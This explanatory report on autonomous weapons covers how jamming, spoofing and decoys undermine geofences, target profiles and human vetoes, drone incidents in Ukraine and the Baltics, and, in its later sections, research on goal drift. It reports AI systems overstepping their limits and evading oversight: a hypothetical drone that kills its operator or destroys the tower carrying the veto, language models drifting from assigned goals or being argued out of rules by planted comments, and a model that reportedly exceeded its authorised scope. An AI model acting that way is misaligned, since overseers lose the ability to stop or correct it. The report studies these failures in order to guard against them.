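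On 21 November, the conference agreed that the experts should develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. This goes further than the group's earlier mandate to discuss elements of a possible instrument, but it does not authorise treaty negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Human Rights Watch accused the states of putting off the problem. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), one diplomat from a country that wants new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

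Some observers and former officers want states to prepare for negotiations outside the convention, where no single country could block a text. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions this way. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties, and both would probably stay out of a similar one on autonomous weapons. Horowitz warned in February, as Volpi Hiebert notes, that the UN talks could become disconnected from what militaries are doing. A treaty without the main producers would be open to the same criticism, though it would bind the states that joined and might discourage their companies from supplying others.

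Even a binding instrument might not ban unpredictable weapons. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, reported that one delegation called for such a ban at consultations before the March session, while others complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was no longer in the draft.

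## What jamming, false signals and decoys do to each limit

A weapon that behaves predictably on a test range can still depart from its purpose in war, because almost every limit on it depends on information that an enemy can block or falsify. The radar-hunting munition must know its position to stay inside the box, needs sensor readings to recognise a radar, and needs a radio link to receive a command to stop. Each anchoring mechanism fails differently when its information is missing than when it is wrong.

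| Mechanism | Input it needs | If the input is lost | If the input is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence | The munition's own position | It can circle, turn back or dive while its last good position is still fresh | It keeps to a boundary that lies in the wrong place on the ground |
| Time limit | Time since launch | An on-board clock keeps running; a clock that needs an outside signal may stop | The mission ends too early or too late |
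| Target profile | Sensor readings of the object | No match, so no attack | It attacks a decoy or a bystander, or passes over a disguised target |
| Run-time monitor | Position, speed, target data and an intact list of rules | It can block the attack and switch to a backup | It approves a violation as safe |
| Encoded intent | News of whether the purpose still holds | It pursues an outdated purpose, or cancels a useful attack | It continues or cancels for a reason that is untrue |
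| Human veto | A working link and a true picture | Nobody can stop the attack, unless silence itself stops it | The operator lets a wrong attack go ahead, or an impostor sends the command |

Fuel is a rare exception, because it runs out whatever signals the munition receives.

### Why a false input is worse than a lost one

A receiver can detect that a signal has stopped, so designers can choose in advance what the munition does next. Most of the possible fallbacks keep it from attacking anything new. But a false position arrives on time, in the right format and with a small stated error, so nothing triggers the fallback.

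A run-time monitor would not have stopped the spoofed munition in the earlier example from attacking an allied radar outside the box. The monitor would have compared the false coordinates with the correct boundary, found them inside, and approved the attack. An investigator who relied on the munition's log would also wrongly conclude that the attack was inside the box.

Suppose an enemy jams satellite navigation on 20 missions out of 100 and spoofs it on 5. If the munition always aborts when it loses the signal, the 20 jammed missions cause no boundary violations. If its checks catch four of the five false signals, one mission goes ahead with a false position, so spoofing causes every violation even though jamming is four times as common.

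A weapon's software can check a position fix against other evidence. A munition that flies at 30 m/s cannot move 3 km in 10 seconds, so the software can reject a fix that jumps that far. But the check must allow for sensor error, so it accepts false readings that fall within that tolerance. A tighter tolerance catches more false readings but also rejects more true ones, which causes needless aborts.

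Losing the communications link to the operator is safe only if the weapon is designed to stop when that happens. If the operator has only a veto, the weapon proceeds unless it receives an objection, so jamming that blocks the objection lets the attack continue.

### Satellite navigation and the drones that strayed

Satellite navigation signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so they are easy to jam. The best-documented consequences involve Ukraine's long-range strike drones. Such drones generally fly to coordinates people have programmed, so they are not necessarily autonomous weapons, but they need a correct position just as a geofence does.

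In March 2026, drones that Ukraine had sent to attack Russian ports came down in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia within about 48 hours, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). One struck the chimney of an Estonian power station. Officials and analysts thought Russian jamming and spoofing were a likely cause, but it was unclear whether Russia was steering the drones into NATO countries or only protecting its ports.

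On 7 May, two more drones hit an empty fuel depot 40 km inside Latvia and damaged four tanks. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that Ukraine had launched them and said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) calls his statement the strongest public confirmation yet of such a tactic. However, the claim comes from a government with a motive to blame Russia for errors by its own drones.

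On 19 May, a NATO fighter shot down another Ukrainian drone over Estonia. The Estonian military said this happened during heavy Russian electronic warfare, including GPS spoofing and jamming, according to Japan Today's *Ukrainian drone shot down by NATO jet over Estonia*.

The Turkish news agency Anadolu used official figures to count at least eight cases in the three countries from March onwards. Marek Kohv, of an Estonian security think tank, told the agency that interference was a "technically plausible" explanation and that such cases were still relatively rare given how many drones Ukraine was sending towards north-western Russia. Moscow suggests Ukraine may be using Baltic territory for its attacks, which Ukraine and the Baltic states deny.

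The public record therefore shows where several drones came down and who launched them, and the Estonian military supports the claim of interference. Only Ukraine says the drones were deliberately redirected. A drone that had lost its satellite signal could also have strayed this far. Some of the targets were up to 1,000 km from Ukrainian territory, and over that distance a constant heading error of 2 degrees puts a drone 35 km off course. A crash site does not show whether the drone had lost its position fix or received a false one. In either case, any fallback behaviour these drones had failed to keep them out of friendly countries.

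### Steering by camera

A drone can navigate without satellites by comparing its camera's picture with stored images of the ground. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone expert known as Flash, expects both sides to need this. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), he predicts that electronic warfare will eventually make satellite navigation impossible over all of Russia.

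Radio jamming does not affect a camera, but fog, smoke and darkness can, and open water has no landmarks to match. Software can detect a blank picture. It is more dangerous when the picture matches the wrong place, which may happen because two villages look alike or because shelling has changed a village since the stored image was taken. Neither side appears to have published how often this happens.

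Camera guidance can also change how people specify a target. Beskrestnov says the operator of such a drone doesn't need to choose a specific target and can send it in a certain direction until it comes to the first warehouse. When planners choose a building by its coordinates, somebody can look up what it contains. If the instruction is to attack the first warehouse, the target depends on the drone's route and what comes into view, and a navigation error leads to a different building that still fits the description.

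### Decoys, camouflage and altered images

Camouflage hides features that the target profile needs for a match. If a net hides the radar, the munition attacks nothing, which is safe for bystanders but dangerous for the aircraft that have to cross the box. Commanders may respond by loosening the profile so that partly hidden radars still match, but more lorries will then match too.

A decoy supplies false information. Suppose the box contains one real radar and four decoys that the munition cannot tell apart from it. A single munition has a 20% chance of hitting the radar. If several munitions choose independently, the commander needs 11 of them for a 90% chance, since

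1 − 0.8^11 ≈ 0.91

Five munitions would be enough if each could learn which objects the others had destroyed, but that requires a communications link. Attacking a decoy wastes a munition and, if the decoy is beside a house, also endangers the people inside.

An altered image can deceive software without deceiving a person. In the tests that Amoroso and Tamburrini cite, researchers deliberately altered the school bus and the turtle, but people could still recognise both. An operator with a clear picture is therefore a good safeguard against this kind of deception. An operator is less useful against a realistic decoy, which is designed to fool people too. A second type of sensor, such as one that detects heat from the object, may help more in that case.

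Raising the required confidence does little against either, just as it does little with an unfamiliar lorry. The tests with altered images show that such deception is possible, but they do not measure how well it works against a weapon that views a dusty vehicle from a changing angle. No military appears to have published figures on how well it works against a weapon in service, or on how often its weapons attack decoys.

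### Captured weapons and compromised software

An enemy who knows a weapon's target profile can make better decoys. According to Ukrainian officials, some of Russia's AI-guided drones failed to explode, and the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was unencrypted. The officials say they could view its stored terrain images and examine code that showed which types of target the drone was trained to recognise. Encryption would make this harder, but a commander who loses many munitions should probably assume that the enemy will learn their target profiles.

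An intruder who compromises the software can change the limits themselves. If the intruder moved the boundary or added an entry to the list of permitted targets before launch, the run-time monitor would enforce the altered rules even if every sensor worked perfectly. Comparing the sensors with each other would not reveal the tampering, because their readings would be correct.

Tampering has to be dealt with before launch, when people can check that the software and mission data on board match the versions they approved. A small monitor makes this check easier. Arkin's requirement of two-key permission for changes to the permanent constraints also helps prevent unapproved changes. A crash is easier to deal with than tampering, because a separate circuit can detect that the computer has stopped responding and disarm the warhead.

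### The abort dilemma

An enemy can use jamming as a defence against a weapon that aborts whenever its link fails, even though aborting seems like the cautious choice. If the enemy jams 70% of missions, the munition can complete at most 30%, and the commander would have to launch more than three munitions for each one able to attack.

Even 30% may overstate its value. An enemy will probably put jammers near the things it most wants to protect, so the missions that go ahead may be the least important ones. Success also encourages the enemy to jam more.

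If the munition continues after jamming cuts its link to the operator, the operator can no longer veto the strike. This happens when an operator would have the most to correct, because the enemy is actively interfering and the munition's other inputs may be unreliable too.

The size of this trade-off depends on error rates that nobody has published, so the figures here are hypothetical. Suppose that in half of the 70 jammed missions, the operator approves a target before the link fails. Suppose also that an attack goes wrong 0.2% of the time if the operator is still in contact, 1.2% if the munition continues alone against an approved target, and 5% if it selects a target by itself under jamming. The second rate is higher than the first because the situation may change after approval. Assume that every mission the munition does not abort ends in an attack.

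| Rule when the link fails | Attacks per 100 missions | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Always abort | 30 | 0.06 |
| Continue only against a target a person has approved | 65 | 0.48 |
| Continue, and select a new target if there is none | 100 | 2.23 |

Letting the munition continue against approved targets after the link fails more than doubles the number of attacks, and about one in 83 of the extra attacks is wrong. Letting it select its own targets adds another 35 attacks, of which one in 20 is wrong. Under that rule, 97% of all wrong attacks happen after the link has failed.

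Armies feel the drawbacks of aborting more directly than bystanders feel the benefits. Monocle's *Balancing ethics and efficiency* points out that Ukraine has strong incentives to make its drones more autonomous because remotely controlled ones become ineffective once the enemy cuts the link. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering ending the requirement that humans always choose targets. One argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

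That argument is about military disadvantage and does not show that a weapon cut off from its operators will choose well. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) calls on the Pentagon to specify when humans can and cannot be out of the loop, because Directive 3000.09 is especially unclear about this when an enemy is jamming.

### What cut-off drones have done in Ukraine

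The most common response in Ukraine has been to automate only the last part of the flight. A pilot selects a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone on it if the link fails during the approach. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reported that systems with such functions typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

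Evidence of more independent weapons has grown since then. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, agrees with Ukrainian intelligence that Russia's V2U drone selects its own targets, and also reports that it flies autonomously when the enemy cuts off its navigation or communications. She infers this from how the drone behaves in battle, which does not always show whether a person selected the target earlier.

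In a claim made public on 10 June 2026, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator mode", in which they searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The test reportedly took place near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The drones are said to have cut their own communications link, so enemy jamming was not the reason they operated without oversight.

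*Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy made the claim to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. People inferred the deaths from a later check with piloted drones. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially says it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. The claim therefore rests on one person in the drone business. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons without a data link may leave no video or operator logs, which would make both a false claim and a real violation hard to expose.

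Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky had recently dismissed as defence minister, acknowledged something similar in July, saying that Ukraine had tested a drone in strikes on occupied Crimea that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot. Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, reports that the drone has not gone into mass production. Fedorov was in a position to know, but he campaigns for such weapons and would like to work for a company that makes them. He gave no count of correct and mistaken attacks.

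The 6 July strike in Zaporizhzhia, which killed three people near a petrol station, left more evidence. Drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and a forensic team that examined wreckage, cited in Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, say operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and that it then chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, it failed to get round a building near the station and exploded.

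The drone apparently had no antenna, so there was no link for Ukraine to jam or for the drone's operators to use to call it off. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the drones but no antennas for contact with an operator. Five days before the strike, BlackSeaNews had carried Beskrestnov's report that another Russian drone of the same type, a Molniya, had attacked without a control antenna.

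Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin model. However, the photographs show parts from two other, similar drones, and Meduza notes that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people. The account of how that drone worked therefore depends on Ukrainian officials and experts.

The drone also may not have been autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. People chose the petrol station, and its tanks could count as a "specific target group", which would make the drone semi-autonomous even though nobody could stop it. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described it as a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

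The immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been a steering error, not a mistaken choice of target. Better navigation might have saved those three people but taken the drone to the propane tanks, where it could have killed others. Local air-defence officials say Russia has been aiming at petrol stations in its tests. Anchoring mechanisms hold a weapon to its user's purpose, so they do little to protect civilians when that purpose is to attack a civilian site.

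### How far the partial answers help

Several sensors make a false input easier to detect, provided they fail for different reasons. Two position sensors can disagree, but the software cannot tell from this which is wrong. With three, it can accept the reading that two of them share. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

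This benefit disappears if one enemy transmitter affects two of the sensors. Military Times reports that Russian transmitters block and falsify signals from systems such as the American GPS and the European Galileo. A munition with a GPS receiver, a Galileo receiver and a camera might therefore compute two matching false positions and one true one, and discard the true one. It would do better with one satellite receiver, a camera and sensors that measure its acceleration and rotation.

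Independent sensors also help against decoys. Suppose the munition looks only for a radar signal, and finds a match for 95% of real radars and 80% of decoys. With one real radar and four decoys in the box, about 23% of its matches are right. If it also requires a matching outline, which 80% of real radars and 30% of decoys have, about 44% of its matches are right, but it misses 24% of real radars instead of 5%.

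Growing error margins apply after a sensor stops working. When the munition loses its satellite fix, it can estimate its position from its own movements, but small errors accumulate. Suppose the possible error grows by 100 m a minute and the munition needs 180 m to turn. To be sure of staying inside the 10 km box, it must keep at least 180 m from the edges, plus another 100 m for each minute without a fix.

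| Time since the last reliable fix | Possible position error | Share of the box it can still use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 500 m | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 1,000 m | 58% |
| 20 minutes | 2,000 m | 32% |
| 30 minutes | 3,000 m | 13% |

Under jamming, the munition gradually becomes less useful but stays within its boundary, which engineers call degrading safely. The same method can fail completely under spoofing. If the software accepts a false position fix as reliable, it resets the possible error to a few metres and lets the munition operate anywhere in the box again.

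Expiring permission applies the same idea to the human link. An operator authorises an attack for a few minutes, and the munition must receive a new authorisation before the old one runs out. If none arrives, the permission ends without anyone having to send a command. The designers must choose how long it lasts. If half of all interruptions end within two minutes, and half of the rest within another two, a two-minute permission outlasts 50% of them and a four-minute one 75%. In four minutes, however, a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h can arrive from 2.7 km away. The munition must also verify that each renewal comes from its own side, because an enemy who could forge one could extend the permission.

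The most practical answer to the abort dilemma is to let the weapon continue only against a target that a human has already chosen. Weapons that work in a similar way are already in use. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor* describes the P1-SUN Long, an interceptor drone that can detect a flying target by itself from up to 800 m away. After an operator confirms the target, the drone locks on, follows and destroys it. Interceptors of this kind have dozens of confirmed hits on Russian Shahed attack drones.

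That record supports the method under favourable conditions, where the flight after confirmation is short and few civilian objects look like the target, a Shahed. A munition that pursues an approved radar vehicle through traffic has to keep track of the same vehicle as others pass in front of it. If it loses sight of the vehicle under a bridge and locks on to the next lorry to come out, it has in effect selected a new target. The permission should therefore end when the munition loses track of the vehicle or when time runs out.

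### Which limits fail without warning

A time limit is the most reliable limit in a contested environment if its clock is on board. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million is off by less than a twentieth of a second after 30 minutes. Designers lose this advantage if they let satellite signals reset the clock, because a false signal can then change both the clock and the weapon's estimate of its position.

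Geofences and target profiles can degrade safely when the munition detects that it has lost its position or its view. They fail without warning when a false signal gives it the wrong position or a decoy matches the target profile. A run-time monitor that uses the same inputs has the same weakness, so giving it a separate sensor may improve safety more than a better proof of the monitor's correctness.

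With encoded intent, the loss of an input may also go unnoticed. A receiver detects when a position signal stops, but if a message that the aircraft have turned back never arrives, the munition cannot distinguish this from an ordinary mission in which no message was sent. The regular coded messages discussed earlier would make the loss detectable, though an enemy could jam them.

If jamming cuts the link to the operator, a weapon that needs approval for each attack will not fire, but one that the operator can only veto still can. False signals and decoys can mislead the operator under either arrangement, and the operator's approval may make a mistaken attack look better justified to whoever investigates it later.

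A commander can still limit the damage from a false input by adding a restriction that does not depend on that input, such as a smaller fuel load. At 30 m/s in still air, a munition with 30 minutes of fuel can get at most 54 km from its launch point, however wrong its position fix is, and one with five minutes of fuel can get at most 9 km. The drones that reached the Baltic states had fuel for flights of many hundreds of kilometres, so a navigation failure could take them into another country.

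## Whether learned goals stay fixed

A small fuel load also limits the harm from a munition that has an accurate position fix but pursues a wrong goal it learned in training. An encoded version of the commander's intent gives less protection, because the munition may interpret that intent in line with the wrong goal.

People use the word "drift" for three problems. A system may learn the wrong goal in training and pursue it unchanged from its first flight. It may start a long mission with the right goal and lose it along the way. Or retraining in service may change the system, so that it behaves differently from the version officials approved. The first problem is not strictly drift, because the goal never changes, and testers can in principle find it before the first launch. A change during the mission may appear only in tests that last as long as the mission, and retraining can make a sound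 test result out of date.

### Satisfying a penalty without serving its purpose

In specification gaming, a system scores highly on its reward as written while doing something its designers did not want. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), a white paper for the advocacy group Encode Justice, describes a hypothetical weapon meant to reduce the enemy's presence by minimising the sound of gunfire. The weapon attacks building sites and fireworks because destroying them also makes the area quieter.

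The best-known military example is a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in 2023. In a simulation, he said, a drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human gave the final go-ahead. According to the Society's account, quoted in Willison (2023), training had rewarded the drone for destroying missiles, so it came to treat the human's refusals as obstacles and attacked the operator. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator. In the version of the talk in Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue*, the drone responded by destroying the communication tower the operator used to stop it.

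None of this happened. Hamilton later called the story a thought experiment and said, "We've never run that experiment", in a correction that Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces. He added that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. The story is therefore not evidence of how real drones behave, but it illustrates a difficulty with penalties.

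Suppose the drone finds five missile sites and the operator forbids attacks on two of them. The drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys. In the last column, the penalty is removed and the drone earns points only for strikes the operator has approved.

| Behaviour | No penalty | 50-point penalty for killing the operator | Points only for approved strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the operator | 30 | 30 | 30 |
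| Kill the operator, then destroy all five sites | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy the tower, then destroy all five sites | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The penalty keeps the operator alive, but it was meant to protect the operator's decisions, which the drone can still escape by destroying the tower. If designers penalised that too, training might favour routes behind ridges, as in the earlier off-switch example. Rewarding only approved strikes removes the incentive for all of these tricks, but the drone then benefits from every approval, so it might learn to photograph doubtful targets from the angle that makes them look most like missile sites.

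The story also depends on an unusual simulator, in which the drone can shoot at its own operator and the loss of a tower cancels the veto. A drone that had never encountered either possibility in training could not have learned to attack the operator or the tower to avoid a veto. On a real drone, a run-time monitor that permits attacks only on missile sites would block both.

### What the CoinRun agent learned

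Even a system trained on a perfect reward can competently pursue the wrong goal in new conditions, and so score badly on that reward. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

Their main example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. A software agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, so they could not succeed by memorising a few routes. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

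Moving right and reaching the coin had always earned the same reward, so training could not distinguish between them. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it, and more variation helped further.

It was also hard to tell whether the wrong goal the agent had learned was to run right or to reach the wall. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Yet the part of the software that estimates how good each situation is gave its highest values at the wall, so developers who inspected only those estimates would have wrongly concluded that the agent's goal was to reach it.

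In a further experiment, agents that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and they chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. In another maze, agents earned points for opening chests with keys. They had trained where keys were scarce, and where keys were plentiful they went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. A munition that learned to find generator lorries because they usually lead to radars could make a similar mistake.

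Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from simple incompetence. Let τ be the path a system takes. They compare two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The left side is the probability of that path averaged over systems that each seek some goal. The right side is the average over devices that react to their immediate surroundings by a fixed rule. If the left side is larger and the reward is low, the system is probably pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers tested this on paths they constructed in a small grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for a path that wandered. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments, and for a munition it would require a flight log that survived the impact.

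### How much variety training needs

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun test and found that agents could find the coin anywhere in a new level, even when it had appeared only at random places within the rightmost 20% of each training level. But variety that is too rare may not help. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained agents in three kinds of maze. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the right and wrong goals required different behavior in about 10% of levels. In the third, 1% was enough.

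They also proved that training can leave a system with the wrong goal when only a small share of missions distinguishes it from the right one. Suppose each mission earns a score between 0 and 1, and a share α of training missions distinguishes the two goals. A system that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average. If training stops once the average score is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, training can stop with this system.

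Suppose the radar stands away from the largest cluster of warm vehicles in 1% of the radar-hunting munition's simulated missions. A munition that always attacks the largest cluster scores at least 99% of the maximum. If its developers are satisfied with 98%, its training score gives them no reason to reject it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues favour training that seeks out the revealing missions. It uses regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the score the system gets:

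regret = best possible score − actual score

Regret is the gap between the highest reward possible on a mission and the reward the munition gets. A munition that seeks clusters has zero regret when the radar is in the cluster and a regret of 1 when the radar is alone. A second program searches for missions with high regret and trains the munition on them more often, until pursuing clusters is no longer a rewarding strategy.

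In theory, regret-based training prevents goal misgeneralisation within the range of missions the program can choose from. In practice, it beat ordinary training in most but not all tests. In the maze where the cheese usually lay in one corner, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of levels were revealing. In the keys-and-chests maze, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. That method estimated the best possible score from the best result so far, and agents had rarely scored well in the revealing levels.

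The method assumes that developers can simulate the revealing missions and reward the right behaviour in them. If their simulator always places radars among lorries, no search will produce a mission with a radar standing alone. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train in levels where the coin was elsewhere, without receiving any reward information there. This approach would suit a weapon whose developers cannot label every battlefield scene, but it would also mean changing the weapon's software after officials had approved it.

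### Losing the goal during a long task

The CoinRun agents had no memory of earlier moves, so their goals could not change partway through a level. But a language model that plans step by step receives its goal as text and processes a growing record of messages and actions before each decision. That record can influence what the model does next even though its weights stay the same.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether a language model would keep its assigned goal in a simulated trading firm. The model managed a portfolio with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and the two goals required different shares. In one test, it traded for 30 steps while receiving news and emails that favoured the other goal but never directly told it to switch. In another, it had to pursue profit for up to 64 steps before returning to its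 main goal of cutting emissions. The longest of these runs contained over 90,000 tokens (word fragments).

The active drift score is how much pressure reduces the proportion of the available budget that the model puts into the right investments. If that proportion is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A separate score measures whether the model fails to sell the shares it bought for the temporary goal. The researchers repeated each test with 20 random variations.

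| Model | Score under pressure, with a plain instruction to maximise profit | Behaviour after a temporary goal, with a more emphatic instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | No active drift in 240 runs; small failures to sell in the hardest tests |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Substantial drift |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Almost no active drift without outside pressure, but growing failure to sell |
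| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial drift after only 16 steps |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the worst models in one test and the best in the other, so a model's general ability does not determine how well it keeps to a goal. Drift under pressure almost disappeared when the instruction called profit the "one and only goal". Drift after a temporary goal was harder to prevent, and models were more likely to keep the wrong shares than to buy more of them.

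Arike and colleagues tested whether the models drifted simply because too much text separated them from their original instructions. They replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, and drift was mostly much lower. When they filled the record with nonsensical replies by the model, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that models tend to continue the pattern of their own past behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. For the same reason, a munition's planner that has searched for 20 minutes might keep searching when its orders require it to leave.

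### Newer models and inherited habits

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the original pressure, these models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. Each model then took over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Several continued its mistakes, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini held consistently to the goal. After 32 steps on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the old shares.

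Some models had the opposite problem. When the researchers changed the main instruction after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued with the old goal. A munition's planner that does the same can also depart from its purpose, because a commander may change its orders during the mission.

Results varied with the task. In a simulated emergency room, the models had to put insured patients first while messages and deaths in the queue pressed them to treat the sickest first. When they continued from a record of a run that had drifted under this pressure, most recovered well. Menon and colleagues think the difference may arise because sorting patients is a simpler task, though the runs also varied in length and the models may have favoured one of the values.

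An enemy might exploit a model's learned preferences. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three programming models a standing rule and 12 tasks, and placed comments in the code that argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini was told to put speed ahead of repeated security checks. Under this pressure, it followed the rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. The models mostly drifted towards security and privacy, but Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. If a munition's planner read incoming reports as text, an enemy might stop it with false reports of civilians, or get it to break a rule by repeatedly arguing that an attack would save lives.

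In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports in *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe.

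Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less likely to give up on a difficult task, and that Jain told the Journal it is hard to balance this persistence with staying in scope. A commander wants the same persistence from a munition searching for a hidden radar, but only within its authorized search area. The reports do not show that the model's goal changed during a task. It may have been too willing to exceed its authority from the first step.

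None of this research tested a weapon. The experiments used video games, mazes, a trading firm, a hospital queue and computer code, and OpenAI intended its model for ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. The research shows that these failures can occur in trained software, but not how often they would occur in a munition.

### Learning from the battlefield

Most AI systems learn from a fixed set of data and then stop. A continual-learning system keeps updating after deployment. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a September 2026 opinion article in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that approval of such a weapon loses its value as the weapon learns, especially since an enemy can manipulate the data. According to the article, the drones reported in Ukraine in 2026 were not examples of AI adapting to battlefield data, so the danger it describes is still a forecast.

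A simple target profile shows how manipulation could work. Suppose the munition accepts any vehicle whose mast is within 1 m of a stored height, m, which starts at 8 m, the height of a real radar's mast. After each match of height x, the software moves the stored value a fifth of the way towards x:

new m = m + 0.2 × (x − m)

The enemy puts out decoys one after another, each with a mast 0.9 m shorter than the current stored height. Each decoy is close enough to match and lowers the stored height by 0.18 m. Civilian drilling lorries in the area have 5 m masts.

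| Decoys accepted | Stored height | Matches a real radar (8 m)? | Matches a drilling lorry (5 m)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 m | Yes | No |
| 6 | 6.92 m | No | No |
| 12 | 5.84 m | No | Yes |

Munitions with this profile ignore real radars after six decoys and attack drilling lorries after 12. The enemy would have to know roughly how the profile works, but could learn that from captured munitions. The same shift could happen without an enemy if the software learned from its own mistaken matches.

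### Freezing, checking and restoring the software

The simplest remedy is to freeze the software, so that nothing the munition encounters can change it. The stored height then stays at 8 m however many decoys the enemy builds. But a frozen profile becomes outdated. If the enemy shortens its real masts to 6.5 m, the munition will miss every radar. Colijn and Podar similarly point out that software may stop recognising soldiers when their uniforms change.

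Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, want armed forces to be able to retrain military AI when data or enemy tactics change. But they warn that retraining can make a system that was ready for use unready. Their proposed checks include version control, continuous monitoring and a fallback or kill switch.

Engineers can combine these aims by freezing the munition's software during each mission and updating it only between missions. People can then remove doubtful data, test the new version on a fixed set of cases, and compare its results with those of the approved version. The cases should include civilian vehicles as well as radars, because an update that finds more radars may also mistake more lorries for radars.

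A limit on updates can add a further safeguard, but it must apply to the total change. In the mast example, a limit of 0.2 m per update would have allowed every step. Limiting the total change to 0.5 m from the approved 8 m would have stopped the stored height at 7.5 m, where the profile still matches real radars and rejects drilling lorries. No single number measures the change as well in a neural network with millions of internal values, so engineers would have to limit how much its answers to the test cases change.

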